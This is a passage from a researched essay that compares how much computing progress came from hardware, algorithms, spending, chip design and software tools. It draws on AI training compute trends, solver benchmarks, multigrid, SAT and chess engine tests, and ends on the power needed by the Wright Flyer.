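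He may well be right that computing power is the best single predictor of progress, but that doesn't mean it caused most of it. Computing power could predict progress best partly because it grows steadily, whereas Sherry and Thompson found that improvements in exact algorithms are large and infrequent.

### Better algorithms without better theory

People who attribute progress to algorithms often credit theory as well, without separating the two. Grace quotes a US report on scientific computing, which says that faster computers sped up certain simulations of magnetic materials 1,000-fold between 1970 and 1995, while "theoretical insights and algorithmic advances" contributed another factor of 10 million. On a log scale, that second factor accounts for 70% of the total speedup, but the report does not divide it between theory and algorithms.

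The algorithms in Sherry and Thompson's survey are closely linked to theory, since researchers can calculate in advance how much computation they will save, as with the fast Fourier transform. One sentence is enough to explain why Kadane's method is better.

Every known exact method for Boolean satisfiability still takes exponentially more steps in the worst case as problems grow. Sherry and Thompson don't count a change from one exponential method to another as an improvement, so their measure would show no progress. Yet the programs in the competitions Grace studied became substantially faster on the problems people gave them. Grace found that progress in most of her domains was incremental over a period of years, as one would expect if much of it came from many small refinements. Her data cannot show how many of those refinements programmers derived from theory and how many they found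 by trial and error.

Trial and engineering clearly played a large part in one of her examples, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15%, against 25% for its rivals. Yann LeCun, who had helped develop that type of network decades earlier, attributed the win to an established method, a large dataset, very efficient code for graphics chips and eight months of "trying out various tricks".

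## The case that spending, chip design and software tools are left out

The efficient code that LeCun listed among the reasons for the ImageNet win sped up the network's arithmetic on graphics chips that were already on sale, without a new algorithm. On the third view, much of the progress came from similar sources, which people overlook when they weigh Moore's law against algorithms. These sources are growth in spending, chips redesigned around one type of arithmetic, and better programming tools. Some who hold this view would add better training data.

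### Money and longer training runs

Log shares can separate how much of the growth in training compute came from cheaper computation and how much from higher spending. If training compute grows fourfold a year and price-performance grows 1.3-fold, the log share of price-performance is log 1.3 / log 4, or about 19%. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, its share is about 66%. The remaining 15% could come from developers keeping their chips busier, or from errors in the estimates.

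Published estimates give similar shares. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, and investment roughly 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures give spending an even larger share.

| Estimate | Training compute, per year | Spending | Price-performance | Log share of spending | Log share of price-performance |
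|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 4× | 2.5× | 1.3× | 66% | 19% |
| Genewein and colleagues | about 4× | 2.5× | 1.5× | 66% | 29% |
| Epoch AI | 5× | 3.5× | 1.49× | 78% | 25% |

The shares in the last row add up to slightly more than 100% because the estimates cover different years and are uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 36 to 66% growth a year for price-performance alone.

Whether hardware or algorithms contribute more can depend entirely on how spending is counted. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, combine growing investment and cheaper computation with a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Multiplied together, the three factors give about 11-fold growth a year. On a log scale, algorithms account for 45% of that growth, investment for 38% and cheaper computation for 17%. Counting all computing power as hardware gives hardware a 55%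 share, while leaving out investment and comparing algorithms only with cheaper computation gives algorithms 73%.

Epoch AI has also split the growth since 2018 into the number of chips in a training run, which grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run, which grew 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip, which grew 1.41-fold. On a log scale, these account for about two fifths, a third and just over a quarter of the growth. Chip utilization seems to have improved by only about 10% a year, based on the 22 models with enough information to estimate it.

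These shares can't be added to the ones in the table, because extra chips and longer runs both cost money. Faster chips also tend to cost more. NVIDIA's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its 2016 P100 but costs 5.5 times as much, so Epoch AI calculates that a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. On a log scale, the higher price accounts for about a third of the performance gain.

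Longer runs are the part of this growth with the clearest limit. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of *L* years has to start *L* years before that date, with the chips and algorithms of the time. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *g*, the result of the run is proportional to

*L* × e^(−*gL*),

which is largest when *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that price-performance grows 1.35-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. That makes *g* about 1.4, so the best run lasts about 8.6 months, and a developer who starts earlier than that would do better to wait. Epoch AI expects the leading language models to reach this limit around 2027, though its range runs from 2025 to 2029. After that, developers who want to keep up the same growth in training compute will have to buy more chips.

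### The 300,000-fold increase

The role of spending became widely known in 2018 through OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis usually called "AI and Compute". It compared AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, and found that training compute had grown 300,000-fold, or about 18 doublings, in five years. It also found that the compute used for well-known results had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. At that pace, training compute would have grown only about sixfold between the two programs, which is 14% of the actual growth on a log scale.

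OpenAI attributed the growth partly to custom chips, but mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most projects used one to eight graphics chips. Over the next two years, the largest used 10 to 100, but adding more brought diminishing returns because researchers did not know how to divide the training of one model among so many chips. New methods, such as processing much larger batches of examples at a time, then raised the limit. Without them, a single training run could not have made good use of the extra chips that more money would have bought.

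In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, because the computation used was growing about tenfold a year while computation became ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years. (His inputs actually give 1.05 to 1.3 years; the difference comes from an error in his footnote.) Spending therefore had a log share of 76 to 92%. AlphaGo Zero had cost perhaps $10 million. If a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment and the US government $200 billion, companies could no longer afford the largest experiments after about four years, and the government after five or six. Much cheaper specialized chips could extend this to ten years.

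Growth did slow, apparently much sooner than that, but the evidence for a sudden halt depends heavily on one data point, AlphaGo Zero. The forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimated that the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Carey gives AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. A later list by Epoch AI gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 250 times less. If the later figure is right, the increase since AlexNet was about 1,400-fold instead of 300,000-fold, and the largest run on the list then grew 36-fold between May 2018 and the release of GPT-3 two years later.

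The exact figure for AlphaGo Zero matters less over a longer period. From AlexNet to xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, training compute on Epoch AI's list grew about a billionfold, or fivefold a year. Carey was right that tenfold growth could not last and that money was driving it, but developers have kept raising their budgets for longer than many people expected in 2018.

### Inside the chip

Faster chips account for only part of the growth in training compute, and only some of their added speed came from smaller transistors. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), broke down a gain of about 1,000-fold from 2012 to 2023 in the peak speed at which the company's chips run trained networks. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to a newer chip that was about 5,000 times as fast as the 2012 chip.

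| Source of the gain | By 2023 | Log share | By 2024 | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× | 40% | 32× | 41% |
| More complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 12.5× | 30% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 13% | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 2× | 8% |
| Larger chip | – | – | 2× | 8% |
| Product | 1,000× | | 4,800× | |

The largest gain came from using fewer bits for each number. The 2012 chip worked with 32-bit numbers and the 2023 chip could work with 8-bit numbers, which are much less precise but need far simpler circuits. In Dally's figures for one older manufacturing process, a circuit that multiplies 8-bit whole numbers takes up about 1/27 of the area and uses about 1/19 of the energy of one that multiplies 32-bit decimals.

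Complex instructions also save energy, because each one does more arithmetic for the same overhead. Before a chip can multiply anything, it has to fetch the instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers, which takes 30 picojoules in Dally's example. The simplest instruction, one multiplication followed by one addition, uses only 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic itself, a twentieth of the overhead. An instruction that multiplies two small matrices uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, with the same 30 picojoules of overhead. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, so chip designers could rely on programs using such instructions constantly.

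Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. The chips do this only for networks in which two of every four weights are zero.

The 1,000-fold figure therefore compares different kinds of arithmetic, and a program that needs 32-bit precision throughout speeds up much less. Even neural networks benefit from the shorter formats only if there is a way to keep the results accurate. One method in Dally's talk gives each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale, so that a single large value doesn't force the chip to round all the others coarsely. This method is an algorithm, but its benefit is counted as an increase in chip speed.

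Smaller transistors used to contribute more. Under a pattern called Dennard scaling, they used less power as they shrank, so chips could become denser and faster without overheating. That pattern broke down as engineers ran into physical limits such as heat. *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's account of Dally's talk, says better manufacturing brought only a 2.5-fold gain over a decade, which it describes as "a huge change" from computer design a generation ago.

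NVIDIA designs its chips and pays other companies to manufacture them, so it has reason to emphasize design. Dally also credits transistors only with the direct gains from shrinking them. But designers needed room for thousands of additional arithmetic circuits, and much of that room came from greater density. If the number of transistors on a chip rose only tenfold over the decade, well below the pace of Moore's law, that increase alone would account for a log share of one third of a 1,000-fold gain. The two estimates are compatible because the designs and the extra transistors were useful largely in combination.

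A comparison at a fixed number format supports the same conclusion. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman found that speed at 16-bit arithmetic rose 36% a year, or about 22-fold in a decade. He attributes this to growing transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and specialized design.

Moore's law in the strict sense accounts for roughly 3 to 4% of the growth in training compute since 2018. This estimate multiplies chip speed's log share of that growth, about 27%, by the 13% of the growth in chip speed that came from smaller transistors by Dally's count. Crediting transistors with a third of the gain in chip speed instead would raise the estimate to about 9%. Neither figure is precise, because the calculation combines training with the use of trained models and covers different years. But even 9% is far too small for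 Moore's law to have been the largest factor in the recent growth of training compute, though quite possibly that growth could not have happened without it.

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, proposes a more general split. He writes the useful computation that a developer gets from each unit of energy as

*E* ≈ *E*(silicon) × *E*(number formats) × *E*(architecture) × *E*(systems),

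where architecture includes methods such as sparsity, and systems covers the software that schedules the work and keeps the chips busy. Lu thinks transistors alone no longer provide enough improvement, so more has to come from the other three. He also warns that the four interact strongly, which makes any exact division among them doubtful.

### Tools for using the chips

Graphics chips became useful for machine learning only once people could program them easily. In 2007 NVIDIA released CUDA, a set of tools for writing general-purpose programs for its graphics chips, and in 2014 it added cuDNN, a library of optimized routines for neural networks. Between the two releases, AlexNet's developers trained their network in five to six days on two graphics cards, when few machine learning researchers used such chips.

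In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brian argues that this kind of tuning brings a large gain once and little afterwards. An expert's code may be far faster than what a compiler produces, but a second expert can improve on it only slightly. Dally's figures suggest that the gains last longer. On one generation of NVIDIA chips, new software alone made some standard networks train up to 2.5 times faster in two and a half years. At the pace of Moore's law, transistor counts would grow about 2.4-fold in that time. The software speedups were NVIDIA's best results, not an average.

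Other tools mainly save human effort. Training a network requires calculating how a slight change in each weight would change the error. Automatic differentiation does this by applying the chain rule of calculus to every step of the calculation, working back from the output. Under OpenAI's counting method, running a network and computing all these changes takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the network alone. Testing a million weights one at a time would take about a million runs.

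That saving comes from backpropagation, the underlying algorithm, which researchers can also apply by working out the derivatives by hand. The tool lets them redesign a network without redoing the calculus, so they can try many more designs. Each design still needs as much computation as before, so the tool has no compute-equivalent gain of its own. Solvers and robot simulators also save human effort, and studies that measure only computation will miss that part of their value.

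### One multiplication, ten programs

Performance engineering, which means making a program faster without changing its result, is easier to measure. Charles Leiserson, a computer scientist at MIT, teaches it with a program that multiplies two matrices. FastCode (2024) gives timings for successive versions of the program. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so each version does about 137 billion multiplications and additions.

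| Version | Seconds | Gain over the version before | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | about 21,000 | – | 1× |
| Java | about 2,400 | about 9× | about 9× |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1× | 18× |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 6.5× | 118× |
| Compiler optimization switched on | 55 | 3.3× | 385× |
| Loops run in parallel | 3.04 | 18× | 6,921× |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 2.3× | 16,197× |
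| Vector instructions chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9× | 30,272× |
| Vector instructions chosen by the programmer | 0.39 | 1.8× | 53,292× |
| Intel's own library | 0.41 | 0.97× | 51,497× |

The first version takes nearly six hours, mostly because Python interprets each step of the program as it runs. Java and C translate the program into the processor's own instructions, which removes most of that work. Reordering the loops speeds it up further because the processor fetches memory in blocks of neighboring numbers, and the new order uses all the numbers in a block before moving on. Turning on the compiler's optimizations then produces more efficient instructions from the same code.

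Running the loops in parallel spreads the work over many processor cores. The divide-and-conquer version splits the matrices repeatedly until each piece fits into the small, fast memory next to a core. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once. The compiler inserts some of these instructions automatically, and the programmer can add more.

The whole improvement equals almost 16 doublings, or about 31 years of Moore's law. The machine and the number of arithmetic operations stayed the same, so a comparison based on operation counts would show no progress in hardware or algorithms. But a factor of about 59 depended on multiple cores and vector instructions, which chip designers had added as transistors became plentiful. The remaining factor of roughly 900 was available on a single core.

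Matrix multiplication is unusually regular, so speeding it up 50,000 times doesn't show that most software could improve as much. Most people who do it seriously would also call a library like Intel's rather than write the loops in Python, and the library gets nearly all of the gain in one step. Programmers also have good reasons to accept slow code. Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, describes performance as "the currency of computing", which programmers can trade for other things they want, such as clear code that is easy to maintain. He and several colleagues later argued in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020) that as transistors stop shrinking, further gains will have to come from software, algorithms and chip design.

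### The hardware lottery

Tools may also influence which ideas researchers pursue. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that an idea can succeed because it suits the chips and software of its time, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which did poorly for decades on standard processors, then flourished on chips developed for video games.

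Brian describes how this can continue after the first success. Engineers write fast code for the operations that popular networks use. A network that needs a new operation starts out slow, which discourages researchers from trying it, so engineers have little reason to speed it up. He offers no measurements, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since the neglected ideas never had equally good tools. He also predicted that machine learning would soon slow down, partly because engineers had already made the easy improvements to low-level code, but that slowdown has not happened.

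If Hooker is right, comparisons between old and new algorithms favor methods that suit the available hardware. Current chips have instructions and libraries that suit current networks, so older or less popular methods look slow on them. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting operations instead of seconds, but it is harder to correct for the years people spent refining the methods that ran well and not the others.

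## Solvers and chess programs: old software on new machines, and the reverse

In a cross-era test, researchers change either the software or the computer and keep the other fixed, so any difference in speed comes from the one they changed.

Even this does not fully separate software from hardware, because programmers write for the machines and problems of their time. An old program may be unable to use more than one processor core, and a new one may need more memory than an old computer has. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring this effect by finding how much computing power the new program needs to play as well as the old one did on its original machine, and how much the old program needs to play as well as the new one does now. Suppose the new program can match the old one with a hundredth of the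 computing power, but the old program needs 10,000 times as much to match the new one. Then the software has become 100 times better at the old task, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from its being better suited to big computers.

### The 43-million-fold gain

A linear program is the problem of finding the lowest-cost plan within a set of limits, when the cost and the limits depend linearly on the quantities chosen. In symbols, it is to minimize *c*ᵀ*x* subject to *Ax* = *b* and *l* ≤ *x* ≤ *u*, where *x* lists the quantities to choose. In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of factories to open. Oil companies were early users, and some robots and rockets now carry solvers for related problems on board.

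The classic method for linear programs is the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947. The allowed plans form a shape with flat sides, and the algorithm moves from corner to corner to find better plans. For mixed-integer programs, solvers use branch and bound. They first ignore the whole-number requirement and solve the linear program that remains. If the best plan calls for 2.5 factories, they split the problem into one version with at most two factories and another with at least three, and they drop any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number plan found so far.

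The figure of 43 million comes from Martin Grötschel, an optimization researcher in Berlin whom the US president's science advisers quoted in their 2010 report. *big problems with big iron* (2011), a post on the computer scientist Richard Lipton's blog, reproduces the passage. The production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms. On a log scale, processors account for 39% of the speedup and algorithms for 61%. The 82 years is an estimate rather than a measured running time.

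Grötschel's problem sped up far more than most. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, reports that between 1988 and 2004 the algorithms in the commercial solver CPLEX became about 3,300 times faster on average over many linear programs, a thirteenth of the gain on Grötschel's problem. Machines became about 1,600 times faster over the same period. On a log scale, the algorithms account for only 52% of the combined speedup, though Bixby describes their gain as "far in excess" of the machines' gain.

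His figure for the machines looks sound. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) found that microprocessors' speed at decimal arithmetic rose 59% a year over the same period. That compounds to about 1,700-fold, although the report rounds the total to 1,000.

Bixby measured progress on mixed-integer programs by running twelve versions of CPLEX, released from 1991 to 2007, on identical modern computers. He gave each version up to 30,000 seconds on each of 1,892 real-world problems, averaged the speedup from each version to the next, and multiplied the averages together. The result was a speedup of more than 29,000 times from software alone.

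That factor depends heavily on how it is calculated. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the first and last of these versions directly, with the same time limit and a similar number of problems. The average speedup was 68. This is too low, because the 1991 version could solve only 15% of the problems within the limit, and the time it would have needed for the rest wasn't counted in full. But Bixby's chain of comparisons has its own bias, because at each step he left out the problems that neither version could solve, where the newer version had shown no gain. The factors he multiplied therefore come from different sets of problems.

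*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that Bixby also had an interest in the result, because he ran Gurobi, a company that sells a solver. The same paper notes that time limits make old solvers look better than they were, so at least this part of his method understates how much solvers improved.

### Solvers from 2001 to 2020

Koch and colleagues extended the comparison to the next two decades, using the best of several commercial solvers for each problem. To measure hardware progress, they ran old code on a Pentium III from about 2001 and on a recent desktop processor, which was about 20 times faster. To measure software progress, they ran the old and new solvers on the recent processor.

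| Test | Period | Machines | Algorithms | Algorithms' log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's planning problem | 1988–2003 | 1,000× | 43,000× | 61% |
| Linear programs, Bixby | 1988–2004 | 1,600× | 3,300× | 52% |
| Linear programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 20× | 9× | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programs, Koch and colleagues | 2001–2020 | 20× | 50× | 57% |

The old solvers mostly ran on a single core, while the new ones could use up to eight, along with more memory and newer instructions. Some of the gain attributed to algorithms in the table therefore comes from hardware that the old programs could not use.

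The factor of 50 also covers only problems that both generations could solve within a day. Of the 240 problems in the main mixed-integer collection, the new solvers handled 149 that none of the old ones could, even on the modern computer, taking 104 seconds on average. If these problems are included, the average speedup depends heavily on how unsolved problems are counted. With a limit of one hour, and unsolved problems counted as taking that long, it is 37. With a limit of 24 hours it is 335, or 8,125 if each unsolved problem counts as 100 times the limit. Koch and colleagues sensibly report the unsolved problems separately.

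Faster machines would not have helped much with those problems. The old solvers solved most of the problems they could within two hours, and allowing them 24 hours added only 14. Koch and colleagues conclude that a mixed-integer programming problem almost always goes from unsolvable to solvable because of better algorithms, after which both algorithms and hardware reduce the time needed to solve it.

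Other biases favor the new solvers. Developers had spent years tuning them on these same test problems. Test collections also tend to fill up with problems that were hard for the solvers of their day, which leaves more room for improvement. One team member worked for Fair Isaac, which sells one of the solvers.

The team ran a sample of nine problems with the old software on the old machine and the new software on the new one. The combined gain on a single problem ranged from 33-fold to 43,725-fold. The largest gains came where the new solver needed far fewer branches, and on one problem the number of branches fell from 28,354 to one.

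Extra cores are mainly useful for exploring many branches at once, but better algorithms leave fewer branches to explore. Koch and colleagues think hardware and algorithms reinforce each other less than they used to.

### A new method for graphics chips

As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics chips. These chips are best at regular arithmetic on full tables of numbers, but the matrices in optimization problems are almost entirely zeros. A test that moved a 2020 solver to a computer with a newer graphics chip would have shown no benefit from the chip.

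Standard methods factor a large matrix, which means breaking it into simpler matrices, and this is hard to divide among thousands of small processors. A solver called PDLP avoids factoring. As *Parameter Tuning with Generalization Guarantees for GPU-Accelerated Linear Programming* (2026) explains, it builds on an older method by Chambolle and Pock that restates the linear program as

min over *x*, max over *y* of *c*ᵀ*x* − *y*ᵀ*Kx* + *q*ᵀ*y*,

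where *K* and *q* describe the limits. One can think of *y* as a list of prices for breaking them. The solver adjusts the plan *x* a little in response to the prices, then raises the prices of the limits that the plan still breaks, and repeats. Each round consists mostly of multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers, which graphics chips can do quickly.

The method still needed changes to suit the chips. PDLP restarts from time to time to speed up, and its original rule for choosing when to restart required a sequence of steps that graphics chips handle badly, so the developers of cuPDLP, a version for graphics chips, replaced the rule. A later version, cuPDLPx, also dropped the usual practice of adjusting the step size during a run, according to *B³-PWL* (2026), which uses cuPDLPx inside a branch-and-bound solver.

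First-order methods running on graphics chips now compete with commercial solvers on large linear programs, according to *On the Relationships among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming* (2025). *D-PDLP* (2026) describes the traditional methods as still highly effective for small and medium problems. The gain on large problems comes from both the chip and the first-order methods, since the standard solvers could not use the chip and much of the appeal of first-order methods is that they run well on it.

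### The Poisson equation

Optimization solvers have to be timed to measure how much they have improved, but for some other numerical methods mathematicians can calculate the gain in advance. The standard example is the Poisson equation, which relates a quantity such as electric potential, or the pressure in some airflow simulations, to its sources. To solve it in a cube, a program fills the cube with a grid of points, *n* along each edge, and finds the value at each of the *n*³ points. Each point gives one equation relating its value to those of its six neighbors, so there are *n*³ equations with *n*³ unknowns.

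Banded elimination removes the unknowns one at a time. If the program numbers the points layer by layer, a point and its neighbor in the next layer are *n*² places apart, so the nonzero entries of the matrix lie in a band about *n*² wide. Removing one unknown changes up to about *n*² × *n*² = *n*⁴ entries. Removing all *n*³ unknowns therefore takes about *n*⁷ steps.

Another approach is to guess the values and repeatedly correct each one using its neighbors. This soon removes errors that vary sharply from point to point, but errors that stretch across the whole cube fade slowly, because each correction reaches only the neighboring points. Multigrid solves this by moving the remaining error to a grid with half as many points along each edge, where a broad error spans fewer points. It repeats this on coarser grids, then carries the corrections back to the original grid. Each grid has an eighth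 as many points as the one before, so all the coarser grids together add about a seventh to the work. The textbook *Applied Numerical Linear Algebra* notes that multigrid does a constant amount of work per unknown, so the total is proportional to *n*³.

The saving is therefore about *n*⁷/*n*³ = *n*⁴. For *n* = 64 this is 16.8 million, or 24 doublings. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) estimates that Moore's law brought the same gain over an equivalent period. On finer grids the gain from algorithms is larger than the gain from Moore's law, since doubling *n* multiplies the saving by 16.

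The comparison overstates multigrid's advantage, partly because it ignores constant factors. *Multigrid Methods in Lattice Field Computations* gives the standard cost as up to ten times the work of multiplying the matrix by a list of numbers. With seven entries per equation, that could mean 70 multiplications per unknown, which would reduce the saving to a factor of about 240,000.

A better method than elimination was also available at the start. *Algorithmic Progress in Solving Partial Differential Equations* (Rice, 1976) lists the Gauss–Seidel method, a form of repeated correction, among the methods in use in 1945. By Rice's formula, it needs about 18*n*⁵ multiplications. For *n* = 64 that is 19 billion, against 4.4 trillion for elimination, so multigrid's saving over Gauss–Seidel is only about 1,000-fold. The saving grows with *n*², and at *n* = 1,000 it is about 260,000-fold.

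Rice made his own estimate of progress from 1945 to 1975 and found a roughly 53,000-fold gain for three-dimensional solutions accurate to 0.1%, without multigrid. Much of the gain came from more accurate formulas that needed 8 points along each edge instead of 30. But mathematicians had analyzed the fastest method on his list without yet trying it in practice.

### Twenty years of SAT solvers

Researchers have tested all four combinations of old and new solvers and computers on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared three old solvers on a new computer with three new solvers on an old one. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one had an Intel Xeon from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

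| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Solved by at least one old solver** | **87** | **124** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Solved by at least one new solver** | **124** | **198** |

On average, the new solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems and the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. The two groups tied at 124 if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group could solve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) treats these results as evidence that algorithms mattered as much as hardware.

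The old solvers on the old computer solved 87 problems. Replacing only the computer added 37, and so did replacing only the solvers. Replacing both added 111, which is 37 more than the two separate gains combined, so a third of the improvement required both. The true share may be higher, because the new solvers on the new computer solved 198 problems, close to the maximum of 200, which left little room to measure any further gain.

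Some solvers depended on hardware much more than others. Grasp gained almost nothing from twenty years of faster machines, while siege solved two and a half times as many problems on the new computer as on the old one. MapleSat19 was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

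They also gave both sides recent operating systems and compilers, partly because they could not get the old ones to run, so the test does not measure twenty years of progress in those tools. They chose problems that old solvers had some chance of solving but that were not trivial for new ones. A collection of today's hardest problems would have favored the new solvers, though many of those problems would not have fit on the old computer.

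### Chess on a 1994 desktop

In the 2020 forum post *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke tested how well a modern chess program would have played on old computers by limiting the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine to match the speed of past processors. The program reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second, slightly less than the 70 million a desktop processor from 1994 could execute. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

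Hippke estimated that the software's gain was equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude in computing power. The gap narrowed on the slowest machines, as one would expect if part of the gain comes from using large computers well. But Hippke never ran the program on a 1994 machine, and kept its memory at modern levels. Another problem, raised by Christiano, is that chess programs contain knowledge gained by playing huge numbers of games on large computers. A programmer in 1994 could not have obtained that knowledge as easily, even with the right ideas.

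The reverse test was harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke set Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a modern Stockfish on the same machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so it was much weaker, but the match could not measure by how much. Hippke then compared two closer versions, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to play equally well, while desktop processors became about eight times faster over the same period.

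Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress, because running the old version eight times faster closed that much of the rating gap. But the gap was between two programs with equal computing power, so it measures only the software's gain. On a log scale, hardware accounts for 37.5% of the combined 256-fold gain and software for 62.5%. Hippke tested only fast games, and the result may differ for longer ones.

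Programs that judge positions with large neural networks do worse on old machines. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000, although it gains slightly more from additional power. In Go, according to a commenter on Christiano's post, KataGo running on a single core with almost no looking ahead plays better than older programs could on large clusters. But that comparison counts only the computation used during play, and training KataGo's network took far more.

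### Theorems, engineering and old ideas

Linear programming shows that an algorithm with a better theoretical guarantee can be slower in practice. The simplex algorithm takes exponentially many steps on some specially constructed problems. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that another approach, the ellipsoid method, always finishes in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. It was a major theorem, but programmers soon gave up on the method. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) says that no version of it has performed satisfactorily in practice, and that researchers got "astonishing computational results" from a variant of the simplex algorithm that lacks the polynomial guarantee.

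Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 method had a better guarantee and was useful in practice. After researchers noticed its connection to earlier work by Fiacco and McCormick, it led to the barrier methods that now solve many of the largest linear programs. Bixby thinks the renewed interest also encouraged people to improve the simplex algorithm, which most had considered finished.

Several of the largest gains came from old ideas. The dual simplex algorithm, the variant that replaced the ellipsoid method, dates from 1954, but for decades solvers used it only for a supporting task. When it matured in CPLEX in the 1990s, mixed-integer programs ran about 5.5 times faster.

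The biggest jump, more than tenfold, came in 1998, when CPLEX's developers went through some thirty years of published research and built in as much of it as they could. Cutting planes, extra limits that rule out fractional plans without excluding any whole-number ones, were an important part. On a log scale, that release accounts for over a fifth of Bixby's 29,000-fold gain. A lack of computing power probably didn't cause the delay, since researchers had already added some of these ideas to the commercial solvers of the 1980s and shown that they worked. Rice saw a similar delay in equation solving. The more accurate formulas behind much of the progress there were available in 1945 but, by his estimate, went unused for about 15 years.

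Since 2001, progress in linear programming has come mostly from engineering. Koch and colleagues found little new theory, but solvers had become better at skipping zeros, simplifying problems in advance and using several cores. Mixed-integer solvers have improved through a long series of additions, each of which helps with some problems. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), on a recent release of a widely used academic solver, lists two new search heuristics, a new way to simplify problems, and better handling of symmetry and branching.

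SAT solvers owe much of their speed to clause learning, an idea from the late 1990s. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices that led to it and records a new rule that prevents the same combination of choices elsewhere. Theorists have since proved that this can be much faster than plain backtracking. But Fichte and colleagues write that there is no good theoretical understanding of how solvers behave in practice, so developers still have to find out by running them.

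## Aircraft: engines, aerodynamics and computed airflow

Barnett's critic compared computing power to the engines of early airplanes. If airplanes arrived mainly because engines became light enough, the analogy supports the view that computing power drove progress more than theory did. We can use the physics of level flight to check how much engines contributed.

### The power needed to fly

In steady level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag. A wing with a lift-to-drag ratio of 7 has one pound of drag for every seven pounds it holds up. The engine has to overcome that drag at the speed of flight, and it needs some extra power because the propeller wastes part of what it receives. For weight *W*, speed *v*, lift-to-drag ratio *L*/*D* and propeller efficiency η, the power needed is

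*P* = *Wv* / ((*L*/*D*) × η).

Wilbur Wright (1905), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, used the same formula to estimate the power of a crow. He and his brother Orville had made the first controlled flights in a powered airplane on December 17, 1903.

Their airplane, the Flyer, weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot. The brothers' own accounts, collected in *The Early History of the Airplane* (Wright and Wright, 2008 edition), give its airspeed as about 45 feet per second and its propeller efficiency as 66%. The best available figure for the lift-to-drag ratio is for the glider they had flown the year before. The engineer Kevin Kochersberger, in *Reflections on the Wright Experience*, puts that glider's ratio at 7, up from 5 for their 1901 glider. By these figures, the Flyer needed 7,300 foot-pounds per second, or 13.3 horsepower.

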